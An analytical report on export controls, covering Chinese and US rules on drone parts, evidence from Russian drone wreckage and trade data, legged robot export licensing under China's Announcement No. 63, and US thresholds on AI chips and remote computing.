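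| Motor | At least 48 volts, 3 kW and 3 kW per kg, and no more than 3,000 turns a minute | About 25 volts, 1 kW and well over 10,000 turns a minute |
| Propeller blade | Carbon fibre, with a length of at least 648 or 762 mm depending on the design, or an adjustable pitch | About 90 to 130 mm |
| Autopilot | Any autopilot specially designed for drones | A flight controller, which may count |

None of the numerical limits covers a typical FPV drone. Its flights are too short and its propellers too small. A motor needs a licence only if it meets all four conditions, and an FPV motor has too little voltage and power and turns too fast. The motor and propeller limits mostly cover heavy farm drones, a size Ukraine also uses for bombing at night. The autopilot entry has no threshold and could matter more, depending on whether Chinese officials treat a cheap flight controller as an autopilot.

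Under export controls, officials approve a description on paper and never see the goods. The announcement addresses this old weakness by requiring an exporter whose product falls just short of a threshold to tell customs the product's exact specifications. Customs can hold the shipment if it doubts them.

China also made some exports easier. Companies selling drones with between 30 minutes and 3 hours of endurance can register each shipment instead of waiting for a full licence review. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, quotes a Chinese aviation editor who explained that drones once considered sensitive had become common in farming and power-line inspection. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* had let companies send commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar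 members without a licence, because buyers could easily get them elsewhere. Both governments were adjusting their controls to the market, as American officials had done with computers in the 1990s.

### The notice on exports to the United States

On 5 August 2026 the Chinese ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, with immediate effect. According to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026), officials will strictly review exports of listed drones, key components and related technology case by case, and exporters may not use any of the simplified procedures. The simpler route that China announced in October therefore presumably does not apply to American buyers.

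The ministry cited national security and its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. But *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* describes the notice as part of a response to American measures, including a ban on certain foreign robots and power inverters and the blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. Eight days later the United States announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). These steps had more to do with US-Chinese rivalry than with the war, although American companies that build drones from Chinese parts may also supply Ukraine.

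China's controls are formally neutral between Russia and Ukraine, but the two countries' experiences differ. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF reported shortages of Chinese parts while Russian units seemed well supplied, according to DroneXL's summary of a Financial Times investigation. TAF also said that when Ukrainians asked a Chinese factory to make something specific, samples turned up in Russia within a week. This is the account of one company, which competes for the same parts, but trade data are consistent with it. The Washington Post reported that in August 2025 China exported more than 500,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia and little more than 100 km to Ukraine. Both armies use such cable to steer drones that radio jamming cannot stop, but telephone companies use it too, so the figures don't show how much went to the front.

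Ukraine has also depended on China. By August 2026 it had reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules allowing it to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

### Tracing parts from wreckage

Ukrainian investigators collect the remains of Russian drones and record each part's maker, model and markings. They also log every serial number in the newest jet-powered drones, according to NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). A manufacturer can use the serial number to look up the part's first buyer, and investigators can try to trace the part from there.

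In one of the earlier studies, in 2023, the KSE Institute (a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics) and a group of sanctions experts examined 174 foreign parts from three types of drone. B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US* says that 69 percent came from American companies, while the Kyiv Independent's *Expert group* says that 67 percent came from China. The two figures are compatible because the first is based on the parts' brands and the second on where they were supplied from.

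Both can be true if many parts had American brands and reached Russia through China. Of the 174 parts, about 120 were American and about 117 came from China, so at least 63, or more than a third, must have been both.

More recent estimates of the Chinese share do not establish a trend, because they cover different weapons. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2, a common Russian attack drone. *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles* (RBC-Ukraine, 2025) gives a higher figure five months earlier, but it includes missiles. The share of parts also does not measure the share of value. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence counted 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapon systems, with a one-dollar chip counted the same as an engine.

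Date markings are more informative, because they put an upper limit on how long a part took to reach the battlefield. Korabelov.info's *Russian drones with "fresh" circuit boards* reports that investigators found boards printed in March 2026 in drones that Russia used soon afterwards. In November, Mediapool.bg's *В руски дронове, атакуващи Украйна, са открити наскоро произведени европейски и американски* (2026) summarised an investigation by the Kyiv Independent and several partners that found American and European parts made that year in Russian drones. Some Western parts were therefore still reaching Russia within months of manufacture, despite sanctions.

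The main weakness of these studies is that wreckage contains only the parts that got past the sanctions. If sanctions had halved the number of chips reaching a factory, so that it built 500 drones a month instead of 1,000, each wreck would still contain the same chips as before, and an investigator would find no sign that the sanctions had had any effect.

Comparing drones built at different times can give a little evidence of whether sanctions are working. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, compared a Geran-2 from 2026 with one that investigators recovered in February 2025. The newer drone had Chinese substitutes for some of the simpler Western parts, which UNITED24 Media took as a sign that sanctions were having an effect. That is reasonable, but two drones are a small sample, and a factory might also switch because the Chinese part was cheaper or better.

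### Trade routes and prices

Economists study the same question with customs records, mostly those of the countries that sell to Russia, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022.

Researchers look for rerouting by comparing trade in sanctioned goods with trade in unsanctioned ones. If European exports of sanctioned electronics to Kyrgyzstan triple while other exports to Kyrgyzstan rise by half, Kyrgyz growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found this kind of pattern in 2022 for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia. The method suggests where goods are being diverted, but it can't trace a particular chip, and it misses goods that smugglers declare as something else.

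The KSE Institute estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of high-priority goods were worth only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Because this estimate measures the value of imports rather than their quantity, it could understate the sanctions' effect. If prices had risen by half, for example, Russia would have imported 40 percent fewer goods than before the sanctions.

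A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the average price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia spent 76 percent more on ball bearings but received 13 percent fewer, so each one cost about twice as much.

This is the best evidence that controls had an effect, because it uses other buyers of the same goods as a comparison. But Russia may have begun to buy better products, which would have raised the average price even without sanctions. The goods also include many that aren't used in drones, so the study can't show what a drone factory paid.

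Chinese companies also sent at least €55 million of parts and materials directly to sanctioned Russian firms in 2023 and 2024, according to Ukrainian researchers at Frontelligence Insight, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*. The researchers found that the Alabuga factory, which makes long-range attack drones, depended on China for at least 41 components.

### Geofencing and remote identification

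Manufacturers can also build safeguards into drones. With geofencing, the drone's software compares its satellite position with a stored map and prevents it from taking off in or entering a forbidden area, such as an airport. With remote identification, the drone broadcasts its identity and position, and usually the operator's position, so that nearby police can find the operator. The United States began enforcing a remote identification rule in March 2024.

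In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block Russian forces from using its drones in Ukraine. DJI replied that it could set up a geofence over the country if the government formally asked, but that the fence would not be fully reliable and would affect every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's. A geofence restricts drones by location and cannot distinguish Russian operators from Ukrainian ones.

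Remote identification was a more immediate problem because DJI sold a receiver, AeroScope, that could show the positions of its drones and their pilots. This was useful at airports but very dangerous for pilots near the front. Soldiers on both sides soon installed modified software that removed the drones' identification broadcasts and flight limits.

FPV drones mostly avoid software limits because their builders assemble them from parts and choose the software. If the code is open source, they can leave the limit out. CUAV, whose autopilot was found in the Russian drone of July 2025, had announced in October 2022 that it would restrict sales to Russia and Ukraine to prevent military use. It could refuse customers it recognised as armies, but an army could still buy through an intermediary.

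Ordinary owners have much less reason than armies to get round these limits. They buy a finished drone, accept its updates and risk a fine if they tamper with it, while an army has technicians and doesn't worry about aviation fines. Geofencing can therefore reduce accidents near airports even though it does almost nothing in a war. DJI stopped most of its flight blocking in the United States in January 2025 and now shows pilots a warning instead.

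### Failure, or a higher price

Critics of the controls can point to Russia's drone production. The Kyiv Independent (2026) counted more than 32,000 Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launched at Ukraine in 2025, and the order for 2026 is about three times as large. If the controls were meant to limit how many drones Russia could build, they have failed so far.

Supporters answer that the aim was to make each drone more expensive and slower to build. Price evidence supports the claim about expense, but the increase may be too small to matter much. If, for illustration, each long-range drone contains imported parts that cost $10,000 before sanctions, and sanctions have doubled their price, Russia would pay an extra $1 billion a year for 100,000 drones, less than 1 percent of its military spending. The evidence for delay is weaker, since some parts reached the battlefield within months of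 manufacture, although parts that arrived late or never arrived would be harder to notice.

The extra cost may also shrink with time. Shumlianskyi, who wants stricter sanctions, points out that Russia can buy Chinese substitutes without the grey-market schemes that complicate supply and raise costs. The switch that UNITED24 Media read as a success would then be a one-off cost, and sanctions on those parts would have little effect afterwards. Shumlianskyi argues that the newest jet-powered drones still depend on Western technology. Controls seem most likely to keep working on parts like these, which have few makers and no good substitute. The machines that cut Soviet submarine propellers were similar, but FPV drones have hardly any such parts.

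Better data could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would need to know what a Russian factory and an unrestricted buyer, such as a Polish hobby shop, paid for the same motor in the same month, and how long each waited for delivery. Even a large difference would show only how much the controls hindered Russia. Western governments want Ukraine to have as many drones as possible, so they have never tried to use these controls to limit both armies.

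## 2022 to 2026: pledges, import bans and export licences for legged robots

Armies were already using small drones in huge numbers by the time governments restricted drone parts. Legged robots are at an earlier stage: a few companies make most of them, and armed ones have appeared mainly in military exercises. Companies and governments therefore had a chance to act before any army depended on them. Robot makers published a voluntary pledge in 2022. In July 2026 the United States barred new foreign models from its market, and China will require export licences for the more capable robots from 29 December.

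### The 2022 pledge and its exception

On 6 October 2022, six robotics organisations promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. They included Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, and Unitree, a Chinese company that sells more robot dogs than anyone else. People had recently posted videos of guns strapped to legged robots, and Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, notes that some of the robots in such videos came from signatories.

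The signatories promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They asked governments to prohibit misuse.

The robot makers that signed the 2022 pledge said they were not objecting to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use to defend themselves". Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the pledge did not rule out future work with armed forces (Ventresca, 2022, *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*). A signatory could sell an unarmed robot to an army and keep its promise, as long as it didn't know that the army meant to arm the robot. The pledge did not provide for audits or penalties.

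Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign the pledge. At a trade show in 2021, an arms manufacturer had mounted a rifle on one of Ghost Robotics' robots. The company's chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had said that it sold only to the United States and allied governments and would not dictate how they used the robots. Its main customers were soldiers, while the companies that signed wanted the public to feel comfortable around their robots.

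### Whose robots carried the guns

In May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia, Chinese soldiers displayed a remote-controlled robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back. In one drill it led infantry into a simulated building. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* describes the robot as apparently a modified consumer product, and Unitree's brand name was clearly visible. *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* reports that Unitree said it was surprised by the video of the robot. That is plausible, since the company's small dogs cost a few thousand dollars and an army could buy them from a reseller, as both sides in Ukraine did with DJI's drones.

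The surprise is harder to believe in later cases. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, describes a Chinese military video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot shoots a target with a rifle and a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2 model. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* reports that since 2024 the Chinese army has given modified Go2 dogs and larger "Robot Wolves" to all its major formations near the Indian border.

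This evidence shows that Unitree's promise did little to restrict the Chinese army, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the promise by knowingly supplying the army. The US government has barred Unitree from defence contracts, according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

American forces have armed robot dogs too. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a machine that appeared to be an older Unitree dog, and in 2024 the US Army tested a rifle on a Ghost Robotics dog in Saudi Arabia.

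There is less evidence from combat. Ukrainian and Israeli forces have used robot dogs for scouting, but most of the ground robots that fight in Ukraine use wheels or tracks. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators killed five Russian soldiers with three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles. Legs help on stairs and rubble, but a tracked vehicle can usually carry a heavier gun for less money.

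Boston Dynamics, which signed the letter, also backed a Massachusetts bill in 2023 to stop people from mounting weapons on robots, with exceptions for the military. Open Robotics, another signatory, develops ROS, a free software toolkit that many robot makers use. It admitted in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to restrict what people build, and promised only to withhold its own expertise and labour from weapons projects. A robot maker has a little more leverage because it can also refuse spare parts, repairs and updates after a sale.

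### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that uses radio, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of products it considers a security risk. *FCC 更新 Covered List* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) reports that the FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and home routers in March 2026. A new model on the list cannot get FCC authorisation, so nobody may legally import or sell it in the United States.

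Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026) describes the banned category as covering mobile robots above 2 kg that have sensors, a network connection and software for moving by themselves. Yicai (2026) quotes an industry insider who expected it to include leading Chinese robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The ban also applies to robots from friendly countries, such as those made in Switzerland by ANYbotics, which signed the 2022 pledge.

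Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale. The law firm Han Kun explains in *准入式贸易管控* (2026) that the makers of these models may keep issuing certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Makers can ask the US Department of War for conditional approval of new models.

The FCC cited national security and cybersecurity, and the concern has a real basis. A robot dog that inspects a power station carries cameras and a map of the building, and its maker can usually reach it over the internet. In 2025 security researchers found that one of Unitree's older dogs came with an undocumented remote-access service. Dependence on a rival is another worry, because a factory full of Chinese robots would need Chinese parts and updates during a crisis.

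The ban does very little to stop weapons from spreading. An American can still bolt a rifle to an American robot, and the Chinese army can still buy from Unitree. Armies elsewhere may even find Chinese robots easier to get, since companies that lose American customers need new ones. The chief robotics analyst at the research firm Omdia told CNN that many Chinese suppliers already saw Europe as their main destination, according to Humanoid.guide.

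### What Announcement No. 63 covers

On 30 November 2026 China's commerce ministry and customs agency issued Announcement No. 63, which requires a licence to export certain legged robots, joints, software and know-how to any country. A complete robot needs a licence if it meets any one of seven tests. The limits differ slightly for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs.

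| Test | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg with battery at rated load, or 65 kg without battery | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55 °C or hotter, or −30 °C or colder | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
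| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

The announcement does not cover robots without legs, regardless of their speed, although some English-language reports mention "wheeled robots". The armed ground vehicles common in Ukraine would therefore not need a licence under these rules.

The announcement also controls integrated joints, units that combine a motor, gears, a position sensor and drive electronics. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot, its maximum torque (turning force) exceeds 200 newton-metres (N·m), and it delivers more than 100 N·m per kilogram.

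The software entry covers four kinds of program: robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. The know-how entry lists ten fields: motion control, flexible joints, sensors, the combining of sensor data, navigation, robot arms, dexterous hands, decisions about tasks, interaction with people, and groups of robots working together. Both entries apply to items specially designed for "all types" of legged robot, including types that anyone can export without a licence.

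The announcement exempts know-how for motion and task control from licensing if its purpose is basic research. A professor in Hangzhou could therefore send a foreign colleague a new method for keeping a robot dog upright without a licence. The announcement itself has no such exemption for navigation know-how, even if the research is just as academic.

Exporters must mark controlled goods as dual-use on the customs form. As under the October rules for drones, they must also declare the exact specifications of products close to the limits, and customs officers can hold doubtful shipments.

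### How the rules treat humanoids

Press accounts disagree on whether China's export controls cover humanoid robots. Bloomberg, as quoted in Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026), wrote that the rules could cover humanoids as well as robot dogs. The Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) reports that finished humanoids appear to be broadly exempt.

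The Chinese text supports the Associated Press on complete machines. The confusion probably comes from a technical note that defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs, a definition that includes humanoids. But another note excludes one-legged and two-legged robots from the controls on complete machines, unless someone can join them into a controlled robot. This condition prevents an exporter from shipping a powerful four-legged robot as two two-legged halves.

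Bloomberg's account is more accurate for software and know-how, because those entries use the broad definition and do not exclude humanoids. A humanoid cannot walk without an operating system, so a strict reading would require a licence for the software inside a robot that needs no licence itself. The announcement does not address this. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, said it expected no direct effect on its business, so it evidently assumes that it can export installed software with the robot without a licence. Selling the simulator or training system separately is more likely to require one.

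### Three robots and the seven tests

Unitree makes robots of all the relevant kinds. The table uses figures from its data sheets, with speeds converted to kilometres per hour.

| Robot | Weight with battery | Top speed | Other figures | Licence for the whole robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2, an industrial dog | About 60 kg | Over 21.6 km/h | Range over 20 km without a load; works at up to 55 °C | Yes |
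| Go2, a small dog | About 15 kg | About 18 km/h in the fastest version | Climbs steps of about 16 cm | Probably not |
| H1, a humanoid | About 47 kg | About 12 km/h | Two legs | No |

The B2 meets the tests for speed, range and temperature, and any one of them would be enough. Its result on the weight test depends on how officials read the phrase "at rated load", which most English-language reports leave out. The robot weighs 60 kg with its battery, which is under the 80 kg limit, but it can walk with a load of about 40 kg, which would put it over the limit if officials count the load.

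Chinese journalists also cautiously expect the B2 to need a licence. Lü Qian, in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (2026), notes that whether a particular product needs one depends on its configuration, its rated load and the authorities' decision.

The Go2 is closer to needing a licence than its weight suggests. Janes reported an endurance of two to four hours for a 15 kg robot dog in the Cambodian exercise. A dog that walked for four hours at 1 metre per second would cover 14.4 km, just inside the limit. At 1.1 metres per second it would cover 15.8 km and need a licence. The announcement doesn't specify the speed, load or surface for measuring range, so a maker could choose favourable conditions for its test.

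The communications test is even less clear. The Go2 has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and some versions connect to mobile phone networks. These all use radio waves, but the Chinese word in the announcement, 电台, normally means a radio set or station. If Wi-Fi counted, nearly every legged robot would need a licence and the other six tests would be almost pointless. Officials presumably mean dedicated long-range radios of the kind armies use.

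The H1 would be exempt even if it ran at 25 km/h, because it has two legs. Its knee joint is also exempt, although Unitree lists its maximum torque as 360 N·m, or 189 N·m per kilogram, well above both limits. The control covers only joints specially designed for controlled robots, and humanoids are not controlled. If Unitree sold a very similar joint as a spare part for the B2, that joint would need a licence.

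### Whether the tests measure military value

In an interview with China National Radio, *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (2026), the robotics researcher Gao Junyao said that four-legged robots can carry scouting equipment, explosives or guns over ground that wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot cross. He thought the export-control thresholds covered only high-performance robots with potential military risks, not ordinary ones.

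Most of the tests measure qualities an army would want. A robot that works at −30 °C can serve in a Himalayan winter, and a long-range radio lets its operator stay away from the fighting. But companies that inspect mines, oil refineries and power lines want the same qualities. *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (Yi Yuqin, 2026) points out that the thresholds overlap with the selling points of many industrial robots. The tests therefore distinguish robots by capability better than by whether they are military or civilian.

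Weight is the rule's weakest test, because an army cares about how much a robot can carry, and a lighter robot that carries the same load is more useful. The rule does not limit payload directly. It also doesn't mention weapon mounts, recoil resistance or the ability to aim, which would come closer to distinguishing an armed robot. A limit on weapon mounts would be easy to evade, though, because the buyer can add a mount after purchase.

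The bigger problem is that the robot in the Chinese military's video, a Go2, probably falls below every limit. Gao also warned that large groups of cheap four-legged robots could carry out complex attacks, so small robots are a concern too. China may have decided that restricting them would cost its companies too much. According to Lü, Morgan Stanley estimated that industrial four-legged robots would bring in only about 10 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2026, whereas foreign sales of all kinds made up about 44 percent in 2025.

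### Designing just below the limits

A maker could try to avoid licences by designing around the tests. This is harder than for drone motors, because a legged robot has to stay below every limit, not just one. To exempt the B2, Unitree would have to reduce its speed, range and temperature rating, which industrial customers would notice.

Some of these changes exist only in software. If a maker capped a robot's speed at 19 km/h, a buyer could remove the cap, and a customs officer inspecting the robot would see nothing unusual. Jumping and climbing also depend heavily on the control program. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained an older Unitree dog, which weighs about 12 kg, to leap gaps of about 80 cm and climb onto boxes about 50 cm high. Both figures are above China's limits, although the dog still had its original motors. A better control program can therefore make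 an accurate data sheet out of date.

Makers might also avoid the controls by changing the hardware. They could leave out the radio and provide a socket for one, or sell the robot with a small battery that the owner can replace. They could also use wheels, because a robot dog that climbs 40 cm needs a licence if it has feet, but the climbing limit is 80 cm if it has wheels. The announcement covers robots that people can join or separate to make a controlled machine, but it's unclear whether replacing the wheels with feet would count.

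The joint rule is easier to evade because it covers only joints that meet both criteria. A 2.4 kg joint that delivers 250 N·m provides about 104 N·m per kilogram, so it needs a licence if its maker designed it for a controlled robot. Adding 100 grams of metal to the casing lowers the ratio to exactly 100 N·m per kilogram, which exempts the joint because the rule requires more than 100.

The duty to declare specifications close to a threshold is a sensible response to such designs. It gives customs a record of which companies keep selling robots that run at 19 km/h, and officials can lower a limit if they see a pattern. But the announcement doesn't define "close", and officers would need a test track to check most of the declared figures.

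### Licensing software that people can download

The announcement requires a licence for listed software however it is sent, but its rules about declarations and held shipments work only for goods that pass through customs. Customs officers cannot stop a file transfer, such as when a Chinese engineer sends a simulator abroad or a robot already in Germany downloads a new control program from its maker.

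Companies might also be able to avoid the rule by redesigning their software. The rule covers software specially designed for legged robots, so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to an operating system that also runs wheeled delivery robots. It presumably doesn't apply to general tools such as ROS. Unitree has already published some of its training code online. Unlike the American rules, the announcement contains no exemption for published code, so it's unclear whether a company needs a licence to post new code.

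The rules could still matter for formal business deals. In mid-2026 the American chip company Nvidia said it would work with Unitree on research and development, according to Humanoid.guide. If that work involves sending a simulator or training system out of China, Unitree would have to consider whether it needs a licence, and it has too much to lose to ignore Chinese law. Software licensing is likely to restrain large companies with contracts and lawyers much more than individual engineers or a foreign intelligence service.

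### Security or an answer to Washington

China's commerce ministry said that the listed items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls protect national security and help China meet its duty to prevent the spread of weapons. The ministry did not mention guns. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) adds that China gave advance notice to the governments with which it holds regular export control talks, and that it will approve licence applications that meet the requirements. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the Associated Press that China wanted to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign armed forces.

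Others saw the new controls as a reply to the United States. In July the ministry condemned the FCC's ban and warned that it would take steps to protect Chinese companies. On 28 October Donald Trump declared imports of foreign factory robots a threat to national security, and in November the United States tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. The technology site Ars Technica wrote that China's controls "may be a response" to such measures, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026).

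The hardware rules fit this reading poorly. They apply to every country, whereas the ministry openly singled out the United States when it tightened drone exports in August. They also do not cover humanoids, where China has the most leverage. Radar Digital's *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies made about 97 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. American companies that build their own humanoids depend on Chinese joints. Morgan Stanley figures cited by Ars Technica put the motors and gears for one humanoid at about $22,000 from China in 2025 and about $58,000 from elsewhere. If China had mainly wanted to hurt the United States, it could have controlled those joints, but the rule covers only joints designed for the listed robots.

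The entries for know-how are harder to explain by military risk. Dexterous hands are much more relevant to humanoids that might work in factories than to robot dogs. Controls on them would help China keep its industrial lead, whether or not officials intended the controls as a response to Washington. Gao combined both motives, saying that China was now among the world leaders in four-legged robots and could mass-produce them, so controls would better protect its interests as well as world peace.

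Licence decisions after 29 December will be better evidence of China's motive than the announcement. If officials approve heavy robot dogs for foreign armies but delay simulators for American laboratories, it will be hard to believe that non-proliferation is the main purpose. The opposite pattern would support Beijing's account. But governments rarely publish such decisions, so outsiders may have to infer them from trade figures and companies' complaints. An army that China refuses could try American or Swiss manufacturers instead, probably at a higher price.

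## 2022 to 2026: export controls on AI chips, models and remote computing

Since software can cross a border as a file, the United States has controlled AI mainly through hardware, as Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested in 2020. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Customs officers can hold a shipment of chips at a border, and American export rules cover foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology.

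Regulators had to revise the rules repeatedly. Chip companies designed new products just below the limits. Chinese developers rented computers in other countries and, according to American officials, trained their models on the outputs of American models.

### Chips designed to fall below a threshold

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced that companies would need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score, which officials now call total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

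Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP is therefore 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the A100 needed a licence. About a month later Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a version of its faster H100 with a slower link as the H800.

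A slower link between chips makes it harder to combine many of them on one task, but good engineers can recover much of the lost performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that came close to the best American ones in December 2024.

In October 2023 officials dropped the link test. Since then, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip has needed a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it also meets a performance density test. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the threshold is 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have combined small, efficient chips that each stayed below 4,800.

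The revision also created a category of weaker chips that exporters had to report before shipping them to China, so that officials could demand a licence. A chip fell into this category if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link (GB per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
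| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 revision. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so even the reporting requirement did not apply to it.

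The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but it reads its memory slightly faster. Training depends mostly on processing power, while how fast a finished model responds often depends on memory speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training but fairly good for running models, and the thresholds did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed export licences for the H20, and in July it agreed to grant them.

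The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". But the thresholds measure computing power, and powerful chips have many civilian uses. The 2023 limits covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers. The 2023 revision also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

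In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell China some chips far above the 2023 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. Officials now review export applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. According to Compute Law Blog, chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. The H200 is within both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, while the newer B200 exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

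A seller also has to show that the total processing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The seller must explain how the buyer will keep forbidden users, such as military intelligence services, from using the chips remotely.

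### The worldwide rule that nobody enforced

A year earlier, in its last days, the Biden administration had tried a much broader approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for 18 allies and partners such as Japan and Germany. Some buyers under the easier terms still had to promise not to pass the chips on. According to JD Supra, officials had to see that promise in advance if a shipment's TPP exceeded 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s.

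The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would also have controlled the unpublished weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. At a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, about 29,000 H100s would need 100 days for that many operations. In the rule, the bureau also warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train such a model created a "substantial risk" of an illegal export.

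Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and deleted the entry for weights.

### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot import advanced chips may still be able to rent them abroad. A developer in Beijing, for example, can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished model. In early November 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was looking to rent chips this way in Europe. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese companies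 already needed a licence to receive advanced chips at their foreign branches, but Hess described renting them as a loophole in American law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several linked to work as one.

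Suppose a data centre in Finland rents H200s to a company in Shanghai. The limit allows at most 757 chips. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP, so 757 H200s could do the same work in about five months. They would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

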